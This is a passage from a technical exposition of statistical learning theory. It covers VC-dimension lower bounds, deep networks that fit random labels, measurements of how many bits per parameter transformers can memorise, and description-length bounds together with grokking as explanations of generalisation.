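On particular distributions the saving can be larger. Golovnev and colleagues cite a result that the saving is at most a factor of order d. Their class of n rules that each return one bit reaches this limit, since its VC dimension is log₂ n, rounded down. For the class of all labellings, they prove there is no saving.

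A more realistic assumption is that D belongs to some known family of reasonable distributions, but the theory for this case is much less complete. Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable over a family whenever, for each ε, a single limit bounds the size of its covers under every distribution in the family. Dudley and colleagues found a counterexample. In 2023, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues reported in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* that nobody had found a correct characterization of learnability in this setting. Unlabelled data can help more if one assumes a link between the distribution and the labels, for instance that points in the same cluster usually share a label. The worst-case bounds assume no such link.

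### Random targets and real labels

The lower-bound proofs treat every labelling of the shattered set as equally likely, which is unrealistic for real labels. If real labels were like this, a thousand labelled photographs of cats would give no information about the label of the next one.

The proofs use the random target only to show that a bad target exists. With 1,000 equally likely shattered points and 500 examples, a learner's probability of reaching error 1/8 or less, averaged over targets, is at most 7 × 10^(−28). So a learner can reach that error with probability at least 1/2 on at most a fraction 1.4 × 10^(−27) of targets. Because there are 2^1000 targets, that fraction could still include about 10^274 of them, and the targets that occur in practice may all be among these. For example, a learner that always answers 0 needs no examples to reach error 1/8 on the roughly 10^162 targets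 with at most 125 ones.

To get a guarantee from this, we have to say which targets we expect and shrink H accordingly. If we assume that at most 50 of the 1,000 points have the label 1, the VC dimension drops from 1,000 to 50, and the lower bounds drop with it. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. The lower bound for the larger class still limits what anyone can guarantee without the assumption.

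We can't use the VC dimension to choose the assumption. Sutherland points out that the VC dimension stays the same if we reverse every hypothesis's labels on any fixed set of points. Threshold rules with the labels reversed on a random half of the line still have VC dimension 1 and can be learned from as few examples as ordinary thresholds. Ordinary thresholds are the better choice only because we expect them to occur more often in the world.

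### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, using the same training settings. Their main data set, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters fitted all the training labels, whether they were true or random. On new images it was right 86 to 89 per cent of the time after training on true labels, and 9.78 per cent after training on random ones, which is no better than guessing. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

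A single run that fits random labels is strong evidence that the shatter function is large. Grouping the ten classes into two sets of five makes each random label a fair coin flip. If the network could produce fewer than 1 per cent of the 2^50,000 patterns on these images, the chance of fitting a random one would be below 1 per cent, so it can almost certainly produce more. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, its VC dimension must then be at least about 24,700. The count includes only rules that training reaches, so the bound also applies if training explores only part of the class, and that part cannot be small and simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that these networks do not have a simple model class, even in the effective sense.

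Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters that fits every labelling of any n distinct points in k dimensions. It uses k weights to project the points onto a line so that they land in different places. Each of its n units outputs 0 up to a threshold just before one of the points and increases linearly after that. The leftmost point activates one unit, the next point two, and so on, so we can set the n output weights one at a time to give each point its label.

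An image in CIFAR10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so a two-layer network of this kind with 1,649,402 parameters shatters any set of 823,165 images. If D is uniform on such a set, 50,000 examples leave 94 per cent of it unseen, and the average error over random targets is at least 47 per cent for any learner. The Inception network has a different architecture but the same number of parameters, and it was wrong on only 11 to 14 per cent of real test images, even though it had to choose among ten classes instead of two. This is consistent with the bound, because the real images and their labels were much easier to learn than the worst case.

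### Bits per parameter

More recent experiments measure how much random data a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a sequence carried 704 bits. A model that assigns probability p to a sequence lets us encode it in about log₂(1/p) bits, and they counted the difference between 704 and this length as the number of bits stored. The total over all sequences levelled off as the data grew, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 in 32-bit.

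By Markov's inequality, a fixed model has at most a 2^(−B) chance of encoding random data in at least B fewer bits than the data's own length. By the union bound, a family of models can therefore be expected to store B bits only if it has at least about 2^B members. The network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, so it can represent at least about 2^25,000,000 different functions.

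For yes/no labels, if a network with P parameters stores 3.6 bits per parameter, ln π_H(n) is at least about 2.5P once n is large enough. The random-labelling theorem then cannot show that the network makes any errors unless n is at least 5P. CIFAR10 has one training image for every 33 parameters of the Inception network.

The measured capacity depends on how long the model is trained and on where the parameters sit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that the same model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. An adapter with about 37,000 weights in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03 bits per weight. An adapter of about the same size in the layers that process each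 token separately stored 3.06.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, required their models to recall random facts perfectly, such as which of 16,640 entities stands in a given relation to another. They searched for the best training settings and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. The models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all sets of 1,560 facts or more. The paper also reports that the width of the smallest network that suffices grows only logarithmically with the number of facts. The width can grow this slowly because the table that holds a vector for each entity also grows with the number of facts. For the largest set, most of the information must be in that table, because the 49,920 facts carry 700,000 bits and the 4,617 parameters outside it could hold at most 148,000 bits at 32 bits each.

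The lowest recent figure is 0.785 bits per parameter, from small transformers that Song and Ye (2026) trained on random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*.

| Measurement | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, full model | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
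| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, perfect recall | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

All of these are lower bounds on what the architectures can represent, because training may not find the best weights. The theoretical capacity can be far higher. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient for a transformer to fit every 0/1 labelling of N sequences. A million sequences have 2^1,000,000 such labellings, so a thousand parameters can fit them all only if each parameter has about a thousand bits of precision. Ordinary training uses 16 or 32.

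### Why such a network can still predict well

A network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new images, as the lower bounds require. With the same architecture, number of parameters and training method, a network trained on true labels predicts well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no quantity that ignores the labels can explain the difference. This rules out the VC dimension and also Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum for such networks.

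A bound that depends on the rule the learner finds can do better, and the union bound is enough to prove one. Give every rule a description in bits such that no description is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all rules, where ℓ is the length of the description, is then at most 1. A rule with error above ε fits m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Instead of dividing the failure probability δ equally among the rules, allow each one a share of 2^(−ℓ)δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample then has error at most

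(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

Two rules in the same class can have very different error bounds. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule that fits all the examples and has a 10,000-bit description has an error of at most 14 per cent. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random ten-way labels typically needs about 166,000 bits, which gives a bound of 2.3. This bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

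This shows one way good prediction is possible, but not that trained networks achieve it that way. For the bound to fall below 1, the Inception network would need a description of under 72,000 bits, or 0.044 bits per parameter. The usual methods of favouring simple rules were not essential either, since the network still reached 85.75 per cent accuracy on new images without any of them.

Song and Ye offer evidence that speed matters. They trained transformers on half of the division table modulo a prime and tested them on the other half. If we treat the answers as random, the training half for the prime 113 contains about 43,300 bits, enough to fill about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. Networks somewhat larger than that could have memorised the training half, but they learned to divide instead, with no delay between fitting the training half and getting the test half right.

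Only much larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a pattern known as grokking. Song and Ye attribute this to the time each process takes. Memorising random labels took about 15 epochs (passes through the data) when the data filled 2 per cent of a network's capacity, and about 3,600 when it filled half. A network near capacity therefore learns the general rule first if that takes less time than memorising. The network size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, though with a systematic offset.

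Morris and colleagues found that test performance on ordinary text began to improve only once the data exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a network at capacity has to share information between examples. Song and Ye's networks, trained on division modulo a prime, generalised before reaching capacity, so limited capacity cannot be the only reason networks generalise. The difference may arise because modular division has an exact rule that a small network can represent, while no such rule is known for text.
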